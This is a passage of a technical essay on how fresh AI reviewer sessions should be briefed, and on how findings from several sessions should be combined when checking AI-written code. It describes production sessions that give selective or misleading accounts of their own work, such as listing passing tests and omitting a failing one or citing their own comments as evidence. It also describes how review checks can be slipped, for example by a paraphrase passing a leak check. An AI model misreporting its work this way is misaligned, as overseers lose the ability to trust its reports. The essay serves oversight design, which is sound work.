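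Reviewers given a facts-only brief have more task knowledge than those given the artifact alone, but true statements can also hint at where to look. For example, a brief that mentions how the caller handles missing customers directs attention to that line of code, whether or not the reviewer needed the information. Another group could receive an equally long list of true statements about unimportant parts of the same project, to show how much of the benefit comes from the relevant facts.

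This comparison needs the most demanding answer key. The key has to cover requirements that the user stated only in conversation, and it should separately mark the faults that are visible in the artifact, as Farrag's trial did. The comparison also needs sound artifacts that look faulty to someone without the background. If the sound artifacts look sound to everyone, task knowledge can't prevent any false alarms, and the experiment will underestimate its value.

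An experimenter can build such cases in pairs, like the two versions of the missing null check. A careful reviewer with the history can accept the function if someone read the caller during the session, and question it if no one did. A reviewer that accepts the function in both versions is trusting an unsupported verdict in the second.

Such pairs test a specific mechanism, but the experimenter constructs them, so they should supplement errors the model makes naturally. Hidden tests can identify many of those natural errors. People who know the requirements must judge the rest without knowing which reviewer reported them.

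None of the comparisons measures inherited bias, because all four reviewers have the same weights. Adding another model or a human reviewer under the same four conditions would expose some of the errors the original four share.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than most earlier ones. With 100 faulty and 100 sound artifacts and one review of each per condition, the margin of error for the difference in d′ between own history and quoted record would be about ±0.6 if the reviews were independent, twice the difference of 0.31 in the example. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 would take nearly 900 artifacts of each kind. Because every condition uses the same artifacts, comparing the verdicts artifact by artifact should reduce this number. Repeated reviews would also average out some of the chance variation between sessions, but the analysis has to group reviews of the same artifact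 because they are not independent. The margin for differences in c is half as large, so a small trial may be large enough to show that a fresh reviewer complains more readily but too small to show whether it judges better.

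## What should a fresh reviewer be told, and when?

A reviewer who receives only the artifact may raise false alarms, while one who receives the whole history may adopt the author's verdicts. Forensic laboratories face a similar choice. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it with one from the crime scene, but does not need to know that the suspect has confessed. Forensic scientists call the print task-relevant and the confession task-irrelevant. They usually advise withholding irrelevant information and delaying relevant information that could bias the examiner.

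### A fingerprint from Madrid

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways bias could have entered the case. A computer search had listed Mayfield's print as similar, and the examiners knew he was on an FBI watch list. They also studied the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone. According to *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the crime-scene print so that they fitted Mayfield's better.

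Other examiners then verified the match, knowing what the first had concluded. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that such a check is not independent, because whatever misled the first examiner can also mislead the second. In April 2024, an Oregon court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had confirmed a colleague's conclusions, because the second examiner had known them in advance. A model that reviews code in a session full of earlier approvals is in much the same position.

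### Linear sequential unmasking

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. For fingerprints, it has four steps:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and documents its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in this analysis.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
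4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within set limits, and documents every change.

An earlier version of the method allowed any number of changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues considered this too loose, because a documented change can still come from bias. But they did not want to forbid changes, since the suspect's print may alert an examiner to a real oversight. They suggested that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but either require a colleague's blind review for changes to confident ones or forbid those changes.

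A later version extends the method to other kinds of forensic work. Analysts rate each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three scales and generally leave highly rated information until late or avoid it altogether. These are some of the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
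| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Similarity ranking from a computer search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are judgements informed by research, not measurements. In a model review, the artifact is like the crime-scene print, and the production session's verdict is like another examiner's conclusion. Facts about the rest of the project are more like the suspect's print, because the reviewer needs them but they can influence how it reads the artifact.

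### How good is the evidence?

Plenty of evidence shows that context sways examiners, and Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields. The evidence that linear sequential unmasking prevents errors is much weaker. The 2015 article is a proposal without trial data, and the 2022 article presents a worksheet for applying the method without testing whether it improves decisions.

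Ulery and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each, using software that showed the second print only after the examiner had marked the first. In 90.3% of identifications, the examiner then added or deleted features on the first print. In the study's one false identification, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the second print.

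The changes do not prove bias, because examiners also spend more time on a promising match and may notice features they had missed. All the examiners worked in the same order, so the study can't test whether that order prevents errors. However, it shows that a record of the first analysis can make a suspicious identification easier to spot.

The method also requires agreement on what is relevant. *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) found that forensic analysts disagree about this. Software teams may disagree too. In Song's trial, fresh reviewers scored no better when they had the original request, even though it looks obviously relevant to a review.

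*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) describes two alternatives. A laboratory can appoint a case manager, who knows the whole case and passes on only what the examiner needs. Or it can have a second examiner repeat the key judgements without the biasing information. Fresh-session review resembles this blind repetition, and whoever writes the brief acts as the case manager. In Claude Code, the production session normally writes the brief, and it has the most biasing history.

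### A protocol for model sessions

The forensic method can be adapted to fresh-session review as follows, though nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal.

1. Freeze the artifact by saving the exact version under review.
2. Give a fresh instance the artifact and the requirements. Save its verdict, its confidence, the location of each suspected fault and a list of facts that would change its mind.
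3. Release facts from the production session, each with a source that the reviewer can check.
4. Record every changed verdict together with the reason for the change.
5. Release the author's reasoning last, or not at all.
6. Settle any remaining dispute with a test, a calculation or a person's decision.

The frozen version should include the surrounding files the facts depend on, so that a change to the caller during the review can't make those facts outdated.

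The reviewer should get the requirements in the user's own words. A production session that paraphrases them may describe what it built instead of what the user wanted. For example, "A missing customer record must stop the sale" could become "the function handles missing records", and a function that silently does nothing would satisfy the second version.

The list of facts in step 2 gives the reviewer some control over what it learns next. If the production session alone chose the facts, it could leave out the ones that count against its work.

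Step 4 could adapt the rule that examiners may add but not delete. After reading the facts, a reviewer could add findings freely but withdraw one only by naming a confirmed fact that answers it. If it withdraws a finding that it had reported with high confidence, another fresh instance could check the point without seeing either verdict. Under this rule, some false alarms will survive because nobody can document the answer to them.

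The author's reasoning comes last because most of its useful content can be given to the reviewer earlier as facts. For example, the tests may have failed when the session tried a different database, which counts as a fact if the test output still exists. The rest is mostly plans, preferences and arguments for the chosen design. These can help a reviewer understand an unusual tradeoff, but if the reviewer drops a finding after reading them without learning any new fact, the finding is worth checking again.

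### The null check in the protocol

In both versions of the missing null check, the production session's history contains the sentence "we decided no null check is needed here". The protocol handles them differently:

| Stage | The session had read the caller | Nobody had read the caller |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict | Possible missing null check; the reviewer asks whether the record can be null | The same |
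| Facts released | "The caller stops if it finds no customer", with the file and line numbers | None, because the session has no source for its decision |
| Reviewer's check | The lines confirm the claim | The question stays open, or the reviewer reads the caller itself |
| Result | The reviewer withdraws the finding and cites the lines | The finding stands, and a test with an unknown customer makes the program crash |

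A production session under pressure to answer the question might cite lines that do not support its claim. The reviewer can catch this by reading the cited lines.

A guarantee from outside the code is harder to check. If the user mentioned that another company's system always fills in the field, the reviewer can confirm from the user's message that they said so, but not that it is true. Someone can ask the other company or look at a sample of its data, but adding the null check may take less work than either.

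Step 2 should give the reviewer all the user's requirements without waiting for it to ask. A reviewer who doesn't know that a missing record must stop the sale has no reason to question a null check that silently skips the receipt, so it would never ask about that requirement.

### How models treat the evidence in a brief

Step 3 works only if the reviewer checks what it receives. People often trust software too much. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants judged a face as more similar to a suspect's when a facial recognition system had supposedly given it a high score, although the scores were random.

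Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat notes from static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. They used C and C++ functions from real projects, each in a vulnerable version and one that developers had fixed. An analyser listed each function's risky operations, the checks that protected them, and the checks that seemed to be missing. The models then judged whether the function was vulnerable.

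Some of the notes were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a check it lacked. In one of these, the supposed check was line 12, which only returned an error code. Other notes were false alarms that a fixed function lacked a protection it had. Liu and Gao compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations, so the difference is due to the note being false, not to there being a note at all.

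| Model | Vulnerable code caught: true notes | Vulnerable code caught: false assurance | Fixed code cleared: true notes | Fixed code cleared: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning) | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning) | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations tested, and they raised it for two of those in the table. False assurances did more harm. They led deepseek-chat to catch significantly fewer vulnerabilities, as did four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, with drops of 13 to 19 points among those four. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was measured on only 29 functions and could be chance.

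The models' answers suggest that this happens because an alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it often finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances. It could therefore catch most of the false assurances but had not checked them until asked.

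Briefs are awkward to write because the facts that prevent false alarms, such as "The caller stops if it finds no customer", are assurances, which models tend to accept without checking. Shahriar and colleagues found that general cues, such as an earlier verdict of "safe", mainly move a reviewer's threshold. When a model can check a claim, it also matters whether the claim leads it to search or to stop searching.

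### Which parts of the protocol help?

Liu and Gao tried several ways of presenting the notes and found that naming a source was not enough. When they printed the cited line of code next to each claim, deepseek-chat did no better against false assurances, even though the line contradicted the claim. A brief with file names and line numbers may therefore look rigorous without making the review safer.

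Rewording assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, raising detection from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A team that tries a few prompts on a small set of examples and keeps the best could easily overestimate how much that prompt helps.

Checking the claims in a separate call was more reliable. One call compared each note with the code, and the reviewer then received the confirmed notes and a list of the claims the code contradicted. On functions not used to develop the method, deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was six points, which was not statistically significant. In development tests, deleting the contradicted claims helped less than listing them as contradicted.

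The separate check also made mistakes, rejecting 45% of the analyser's true warnings but only 2% of its true assurances. A developer should therefore not let it discard warnings automatically. Adding the check doubles the number of calls.

Some evidence supports asking the reviewer for a verdict before showing it notes. When deepseek-chat judged a function without notes and then reconsidered with them, true notes raised its accuracy by five points. No other way of presenting true notes helped. However, Liu and Gao measured this gain only during development, not on the final test set.

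Under false assurances, the separate check alone gained 13 points over the plain presentation, while combining it with an early verdict gained only six. The difference may be due to chance, but Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to an earlier answer they can see, so the reviewer's recorded verdict may itself create session bias.

A human examiner can't forget the first analysis, but a developer can start another fresh instance for step 3. The developer would give it the frozen artifact, the requirements, the checked facts and the open findings, but wouldn't tell it that an instance of the same model had raised those findings. However, two sessions also differ by chance, so the verdict may change for reasons unrelated to the facts. Such changes are easier to recognise if the new instance has to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each finding.

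All these results come from models by four Chinese developers, mostly with reasoning switched off. The models saw single functions, and that code was enough to refute every false claim. A false claim about a caller in another file would probably be harder to catch.

### Facts and commitments

To decide what to release in step 3 and what to hold back until step 5, a developer must separate facts from verdicts in a long history. A workable criterion is whether someone who was not there can verify the statement. An outsider can usually check task knowledge once it is written down, by opening a file, rerunning a test or reading the user's message. A commitment is a decision that the session keeps to because it has already made it, and in another session it is only an assertion.

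By this criterion, "we decided no null check is needed here" has to be split into a fact and a decision. If the session read the caller, the brief should include what it found there, with line numbers. The brief should omit the decision, since the reviewer can draw its own conclusion from the fact.

The source must also be independent of the session. A session that believes its code is safe may say so in a comment, a README or a test, and later cite that text as evidence. A comment, like the one that misled the models in the Selenium example, is good evidence of what the author intended, but not of what the code does. A test that the session wrote is better evidence, because the reviewer can run it and check whether it covers the doubtful case.

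### Where the criterion fails

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning the person who has it can't easily put it into words. A model session should have less tacit knowledge than a human expert, because everything it learned during the work is text in its context. But that knowledge may be spread across much of the text. After forty failed test runs, a session may have good reason to treat one module as fragile, although no single run shows this. If it writes "this module is fragile", the statement looks like an opinion and the criterion would exclude it. The developer could instead give the reviewer all forty test logs, but this would make the reviewer's context much longer.

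Other facts take too long to verify again. A load test may take a night, and a question to a customer may take a week. The reviewer can inspect the test's command and output, which guards against an invented result but not against a badly designed test. Whoever writes the brief can mark such facts as unverified and explain how to check them. The team can then repeat only the tests that the verdict depends on.

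The most serious failure is a summary that misleads by omission, even though every statement in it is true. A production session that regards its work as finished might list nineteen tests that passed and omit the one that failed. The reviewer can confirm all nineteen and still come away with the wrong impression, because checking individual statements does not reveal what the session left out.

Dror calls a similar process in criminal investigations a bias cascade. Suppose police tell a crime scene investigator that a suicide was a homicide. The investigator may then fail to collect evidence of suicide, and the pathologist may receive the same briefing. Their findings seem to support each other, but both started from the same mistaken assumption. Dror also warns about counting evidence twice. If a DNA examiner knows that a witness has identified the suspect, the court hears the identification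 from the witness and again, indirectly, through the DNA result. A team makes the same mistake if it adds a reviewer's approval to the production session's own when the reviewer's brief described the work as sound.

It is safer to give the reviewer complete records than selected ones. The brief can include the full test output and a list of all changed files, both generated by the software itself. If some facts exist only in the conversation, a person or a separate instance can list them for the reviewer. That instance will also read the verdicts there, but it does not have to judge the artifact, and the reviewer sees only its list.

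### Reviewers that see only three things

Some developers have built such restrictions into their software. Bernstein's *Fresh-context review gate* documents a review stage for code written by AI agents. The reviewer runs in a new session and receives only the specification, the diff and the test output. The software stops with an error if text from the author's transcript appears word for word in the reviewer's prompt.

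The reviewer answers "pass", "fail" or "questions", and only "pass" allows the software to merge the change automatically. A reviewer who lacks a fact can answer "questions" instead of guessing. In the null check example, it could ask whether the record can ever be null rather than report a fault or approve the function. The software treats an answer it can't interpret as a failure, so a broken reviewer never approves anything by accident.

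The check for leaks catches only exact copies, so a paraphrase of the author's reasoning would pass, as would a comment in the diff that explains why the code is correct. The author can also influence the test output by choosing which tests to write. Bernstein's documentation shows how to enforce separation but gives no figures on whether the restricted reviewers find more faults.

The UT Austin slides recommend a more flexible handoff, in which each agent leaves a short record of its claim, the evidence for it by file and line, the commands it ran and any open questions. The next agent can reject a record that lacks evidence before doing any work. The slides also advise passing the location of the original file instead of a description of it, so that every agent reads the same text. This prevents gradual distortion, but the agent writing the record still chooses which open questions to list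 and can leave out those that reflect badly on its work.

### Old conclusions in memory files

A new session in Claude Code can look fresh and still start with the old session's conclusions, because it loads the model's stored notes. If the production session stored the note "records in the receipts module are never null", every later session in the project starts with that claim. The model may well accept such an assurance without checking it. The note also omits the discussion that produced it, so it is hard to tell whether the claim was a guess or an established fact.

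Such a note can become outdated if a later session changes the caller without updating the note. Reviewers in several new sessions could then all approve the same fault, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. A leak check like Bernstein's might not help, because it examines the prompt that the software assembles, while the reviewing tool may load its memory separately.

How often this happens is unknown. The closest measurement is Vaid's experiment, in which fresh agents that received only the notes of an agent exposed to an accepted cheat were not clearly more likely to cheat. Notes therefore do not always carry over the influence of the session they came from. But those notes were not verdicts on work that the next agent had to review.

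Developers can reduce the risk by treating stored notes like any other part of the brief. Build commands and the user's standing requirements can stay. Claims about the code need a source and the version they refer to, and verdicts should be left out. Where the tool allows it, the reviewer can also run without stored notes, as a standard subagent in Claude Code does. To test whether the notes affect the review, developers can review the same frozen artifacts several times with the notes and several times without them.

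## How should findings from several sessions be compared and combined?

A team that gives the same artifact to several fresh instances will get different lists of faults. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical security scans with GPT-5 mini each reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places in the code. Together they reported 243 different places, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 appeared in just one. A developer who compared only the counts would have thought the scans had found the same places.

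### Three tests of consistency

Reviewers can be consistent in three ways, and each needs its own test. In a repetition test, a developer gives several fresh instances identical input. In a framing test, the developer changes something that should not affect the verdict, such as the named author or the order of the files. In a record check, someone compares what a session wrote down with another session's record or with the files.

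| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Random variation between sessions | An error that every session makes |
| Framing | Sensitivity to presentation | An error that doesn't depend on presentation |
| Record check | Contradictions, outdated notes, invented results | A mistake that both records contain |

A model can do well on one test and badly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 21 models which of two answers was better. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when given identical input (reliability of 0.979 out of 1), but it changed its verdict in 36.7% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Some newer models have almost no preference for either position. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, chose the answer in one position between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.

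A framing test needs a repetition test as its baseline. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of 0, which should make its output as predictable as possible. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the pairs. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. So a verdict that flips when a developer changes the author's name might have flipped anyway. The developer needs several runs with each name, and can attribute to the name only differences larger than the variation between runs with the same name.

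Song audited the records of the earlier review trials and found, besides the copied descriptions in one run, 14 sessions with outside models that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The original scoring had counted each of them as a review that found nothing. Eight of the 14 came from one condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the artifact. The model's F1 in that condition rose from 24.6% to 27.0% when Song excluded failed sessions. A team that counts votes could similarly mistake a crashed reviewer for one that approved the work.

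Checking notes against the record also catches outdated ones. If one session noted that the caller stops when it finds no customer, and a later session noted that it passes on a null value, someone has to read the caller in the version under review. Counting the sessions that support each note won't show which one is current.

### Why a shared error passes every repetition

Researchers first ran a model several times on the same question to get better answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled up to 40 lines of reasoning from the same model and took the most common final answer. This improved arithmetic over a single line of reasoning in all four models tested. The method works when correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes lead to different ones.

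Answers in free text are harder to count because two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten reviewers give the same verdict, H is 0. If they split five to five, H is 1. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers, and describe these as only a subset of the false statements that models make.

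When all instances share a false belief, they make the same claim and H is 0. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. On errors that varied between samples, it scored 0.82 to 0.92. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent ones.

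*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) explains the difference mathematically. Suppose no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than 1/L of a model's wrong answers. Then, with enough samples, any answer that gets more than 1/L of all votes must be right. When L is 3, for example, slightly more than a third of the votes is enough. But a verdict of "sound" or "faulty" has only one wrong alternative, so L is 1 and no amount of agreement guarantees that the verdict is right.

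Newer models have the same problem. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, which they varied in up to ten ways, such as by paraphrasing or translating them. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and 78% of those stayed the same in every variant. A shared error can therefore pass framing tests as well. One variation, negation, changes the correct answer and so isn't a proper framing test, but reordering the options alone changed none of the highly consistent wrong answers.

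Consistency still helps predict whether an answer is correct. By the published counts, 5.8% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the others. Most errors were in the consistent group mainly because it contained about 90% of all answers.

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an audit in which GPT-4.1, an older model, was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. That audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), also found that 28% of the questions produced a confident wrong majority for everyone who ran the test. Longer reasoning may not help, because *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found that it made errors more consistent.

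### A second round of review

Song tested repeated review in March 2026, using the same 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors as the original trial. In one version, a fresh reviewer could ask the author questions and, after receiving answers, reviewed the artifact again. In another, a second reviewer started without any of this context, and Song pooled its findings with the first reviewer's.

| Reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 |
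|---|---|
| One fresh review | 37.6% |
| A second round with questions and answers | 30.3% |
| A second, independent review | 26.3% |

The round of questions raised recall from 52.9% to about 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artifact. In a pilot with ten artifacts, a third round lowered F1 further. Song concluded that one round of review is best.

Song gives two reasons for the extra false alarms. A reviewer asked to look again is under pressure to produce something, so it invents faults once it has reported the real ones it can find. Reviewers also drift from the artifact to the discussion about it. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the customer record can be null, and the author might answer that the caller takes care of it. A drifting reviewer then reports that the answer is vague or doesn't mention a test, which may be a fair criticism of the answer but isn't a fault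 in the code.

The pilot's instructions had encouraged drift by asking the reviewer to check whether the author's answers were correct. Song then told reviewers to use the answers only for reference and to look for new errors in the artifact. False alarms fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact, so the original wording was probably not the main cause.

Neither explanation fits the independent second review, which had the lowest score. That reviewer had seen no discussion and didn't know about any earlier findings. The two reviews together produced 18.4 findings per artifact, about twice the 9.3 of a single review. The second reviewer therefore seems to have behaved just like the first, and the low score came from adding the two lists together.

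### Was one round really best?

The scoring made repeated review look worse than it was, partly because duplicates lowered precision. A recall of 52.9% on five planted errors is about 2.6 errors per artifact. Together with 5.2 false alarms, this accounts for 7.8 of the 9.3 findings in a single review. The other 1.5 were apparently further descriptions of errors that the reviewer had already found. Without them, precision is

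2.6 / (2.6 + 5.2) ≈ 34%

instead of the reported 30%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the round with questions, instead of 20%, and about 24% for two independent reviews. These are estimates from averages, but they reduce the F1 gap between a single review and the round with questions from seven points to about four. Repeated review still raised more false alarms for each real error.

As in the original trial, some of the false alarms may have been real defects that Song hadn't planted. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs, but a panel of other models judged 84% of a sample of unmatched findings to be real. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of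 the cases that neither considered inconclusive. The share of unmatched findings that are real is probably lower for Song's short artifacts, and Song confirmed by hand that 20 borderline findings were false alarms.

The result also depends on how Song combined the reviews. When Song instead kept only the findings that at least two of three independent reviews reported, F1 was 39.3%, the highest in the study. That is only 1.7 points above a single review, and Song reports no test of the difference. Song still recommends parallel independent reviews to anyone who can run more than one. "One round is best" therefore applies to asking the same reviewer to try again, not to using several reviewers.

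Evidence from real pull requests supports this reading. *SWR-Bench* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash review 1,000 pull requests, half of which needed no changes. The model wrote up to ten independent reviews of each and merged them into one report. Merging ten reviews raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4% and F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%, with little gain after the first five. Some of the improvement may come from the merging step, which gave the model another chance to drop weak findings.

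Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, reached a more cautious result with a code review pipeline. In two versions of the pipeline, a second pass kept every planted defect the first pass had found. It found three more in one version and two more in the other, but all of these were in one of the eight test cases.

Kwon also shows how repeated sessions can make weak evidence look strong. A version with two passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, and a version with one pass found it in 14. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. But the runs covered eight cases, three times each, and runs on the same case usually had the same result. Counting each case once raises the probability to 6.25%. Two versions with identical instructions for the first pass found the defect in 15 and 20 runs, so chance alone can also make versions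 look different.

### Pooling or requiring agreement

A team can pool its reviewers' lists of faults or keep only the findings that several reviewers report. Suppose a program has ten real faults, and each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of finding each one. The program also has 20 harmless places that look suspicious, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging each one. On average, one reviewer finds six faults and raises four false alarms.

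If the reviewers err independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given fault is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The chance that all three find it is 0.6³, or 22%. The same formulas apply to false alarms, with 20% in place of 60%.

Now suppose the reviewers share some of their errors. They all find the same four faults and miss the same two, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining four. They also all raise the same two false alarms, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising each of 20 others. One reviewer still finds six faults and raises four false alarms on average.

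| Findings kept | Recall, independent errors | Precision, independent errors | Recall, shared errors | Precision, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those of one reviewer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those that any of the three reports | 94% | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| Those that at least two report | 65% | 76% | 60% | 70% |
| Those that all three report | 22% | 93% | 45% | 69% |

Requiring more sessions to agree steadily raises precision and lowers recall when their errors are independent. If the sessions share errors, however, moving from two votes to three lowers recall by 15 points without improving precision, because the two common false alarms get three votes every time. Recall can't exceed 80% however many sessions a team pools, just as the effective number of answers has a ceiling.

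A lack of reported faults is also less reassuring when reviewers share errors. With independent errors, all three reviewers miss a fault 6.4% of the time. In the example with shared errors, all three miss it 25% of the time. *JuryProbe* (2026) calls the ratio of the second rate to the first the "false-consensus lift", which here is 3.9. A team can measure it on artifacts with known faults by dividing the rate at which all reviewers miss a fault by the product of their individual miss rates. A lift well above 1 means that several approvals are much weaker evidence than they seem. It doesn't show why the reviewers miss the same faults, since some faults are hard for any reviewer.

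Paina and colleagues found a similar trade-off on real software. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%. Precision rose from 7.0% to 10.5% when they kept only the findings that all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna reported. These figures count only bugs that maintainers later fixed. When nine runs of Luna had all found a bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs that none of the nine had found. The number of sessions that report a bug may therefore partly reflect how easily language models notice it.

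Before counting votes, a team has to decide when two findings are the same. Reviewers often describe one fault in different words or cite different lines. If the team treats these descriptions as separate findings, a fault that all three reviewers noticed can be counted as three findings with one vote each, and then dropped. Paina and colleagues treated two findings as the same if fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. A model that applied this rule to findings labelled by experts recognised 97.6% of the true matches, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct.

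It is usually safer to pool the findings, merge the duplicates and check each one against the code. The team can then use the number of votes to choose which findings to check first, but not to decide which are true. If there are too many to check, the team should keep a list of the ones it drops. Kwon points out that a pipeline can improve its precision by discarding doubtful findings, and that nobody will know how many of those were real unless someone checks them. Checking a sample of 20 discarded findings would give a rough idea.

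### What agreement justifies

If several fresh instances agree, another instance of the same model with the same brief would probably agree too, but how likely their verdict is to be right depends on how often such verdicts have been right on similar work. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement as a predictor of correctness, so agreement is useful but far from certain evidence.

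In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) give two examples of what agreement can't settle. They ran five identical security scans of small JavaScript programs with each of five Claude configurations, and compared the findings with those of a conventional analyser sold by their company, Snyk. Of the findings that matched the analyser's, 85% recurred in all five scans, compared with 14% of the rest. But two of the unmatched findings appeared in all 25 scans of the programs concerned.

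In one case, Claude reported that attackers could insert their own database commands, although the function only printed the command and returned an empty list. In the other, it reported the same weakness in a function that did send the command to a database, so the analyser had probably missed a real bug. Both findings had perfect agreement, but anyone who read the two functions could tell them apart.

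Once reviewers agree, running more of them on the same input adds little. A test, a different model or a person is more likely to reveal an error they share. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the reviewers all read the same stored note or the author's account.

### What disagreement justifies

When identical reviewers disagree, the team learns that a single review would have made it too confident, but it can't conclude that the minority is wrong. If someone can reproduce the reported fault, a test will settle the disagreement faster than asking more reviewers.

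When a finding can't be tested, such as one about a document's clarity, more reviews can at least show which verdict the model tends to give. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 trials. Each trial compared two answers, so a review with many possible findings may need a different number. A verdict that matches the result of 50 trials may still be wrong.

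Reviewers with different briefs may disagree because they were given different information. In that case, the team should not count their votes together. Suppose one reviewer has read the calling code and accepts a missing null check, while two reviewers that have not read it object. The team should check the calling code instead of following the majority.

### When a fresh verdict contradicts a long session

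A single fresh review that contradicts the long production session is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show that the session is biased, because the two could disagree by chance. Suppose fresh instances and copies of the production session both report a certain fault 40% of the time. A fresh review and a copy's review will then disagree in 48% of cases, although the two kinds of session behave identically. The developer should repeat the fresh review and also put the question to several copies of the production session, discarding each copy afterwards.

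If five fresh instances all report the fault and five copies of the long session all approve the code, the difference is probably not due to chance. But the five objections may all rest on the same gap in knowledge, because any fresh reviewer that has not seen the caller is likely to report the missing null check. The five approvals may likewise all repeat one unsupported decision from the session's history.

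Releasing facts in stages can show which explanation is right. If another fresh instance accepts the code after checking the long session's evidence, the earlier reviewers lacked task knowledge. If the long session has no evidence beyond its own earlier decision, the finding stays open. If both sides have the same verified facts and still differ consistently, the long session is probably being influenced by the rest of its history. Even then, the fresh reviewers may be wrong, for example because their model habitually objects to missing checks. Running the function with an unknown customer shows whether the code is faulty.
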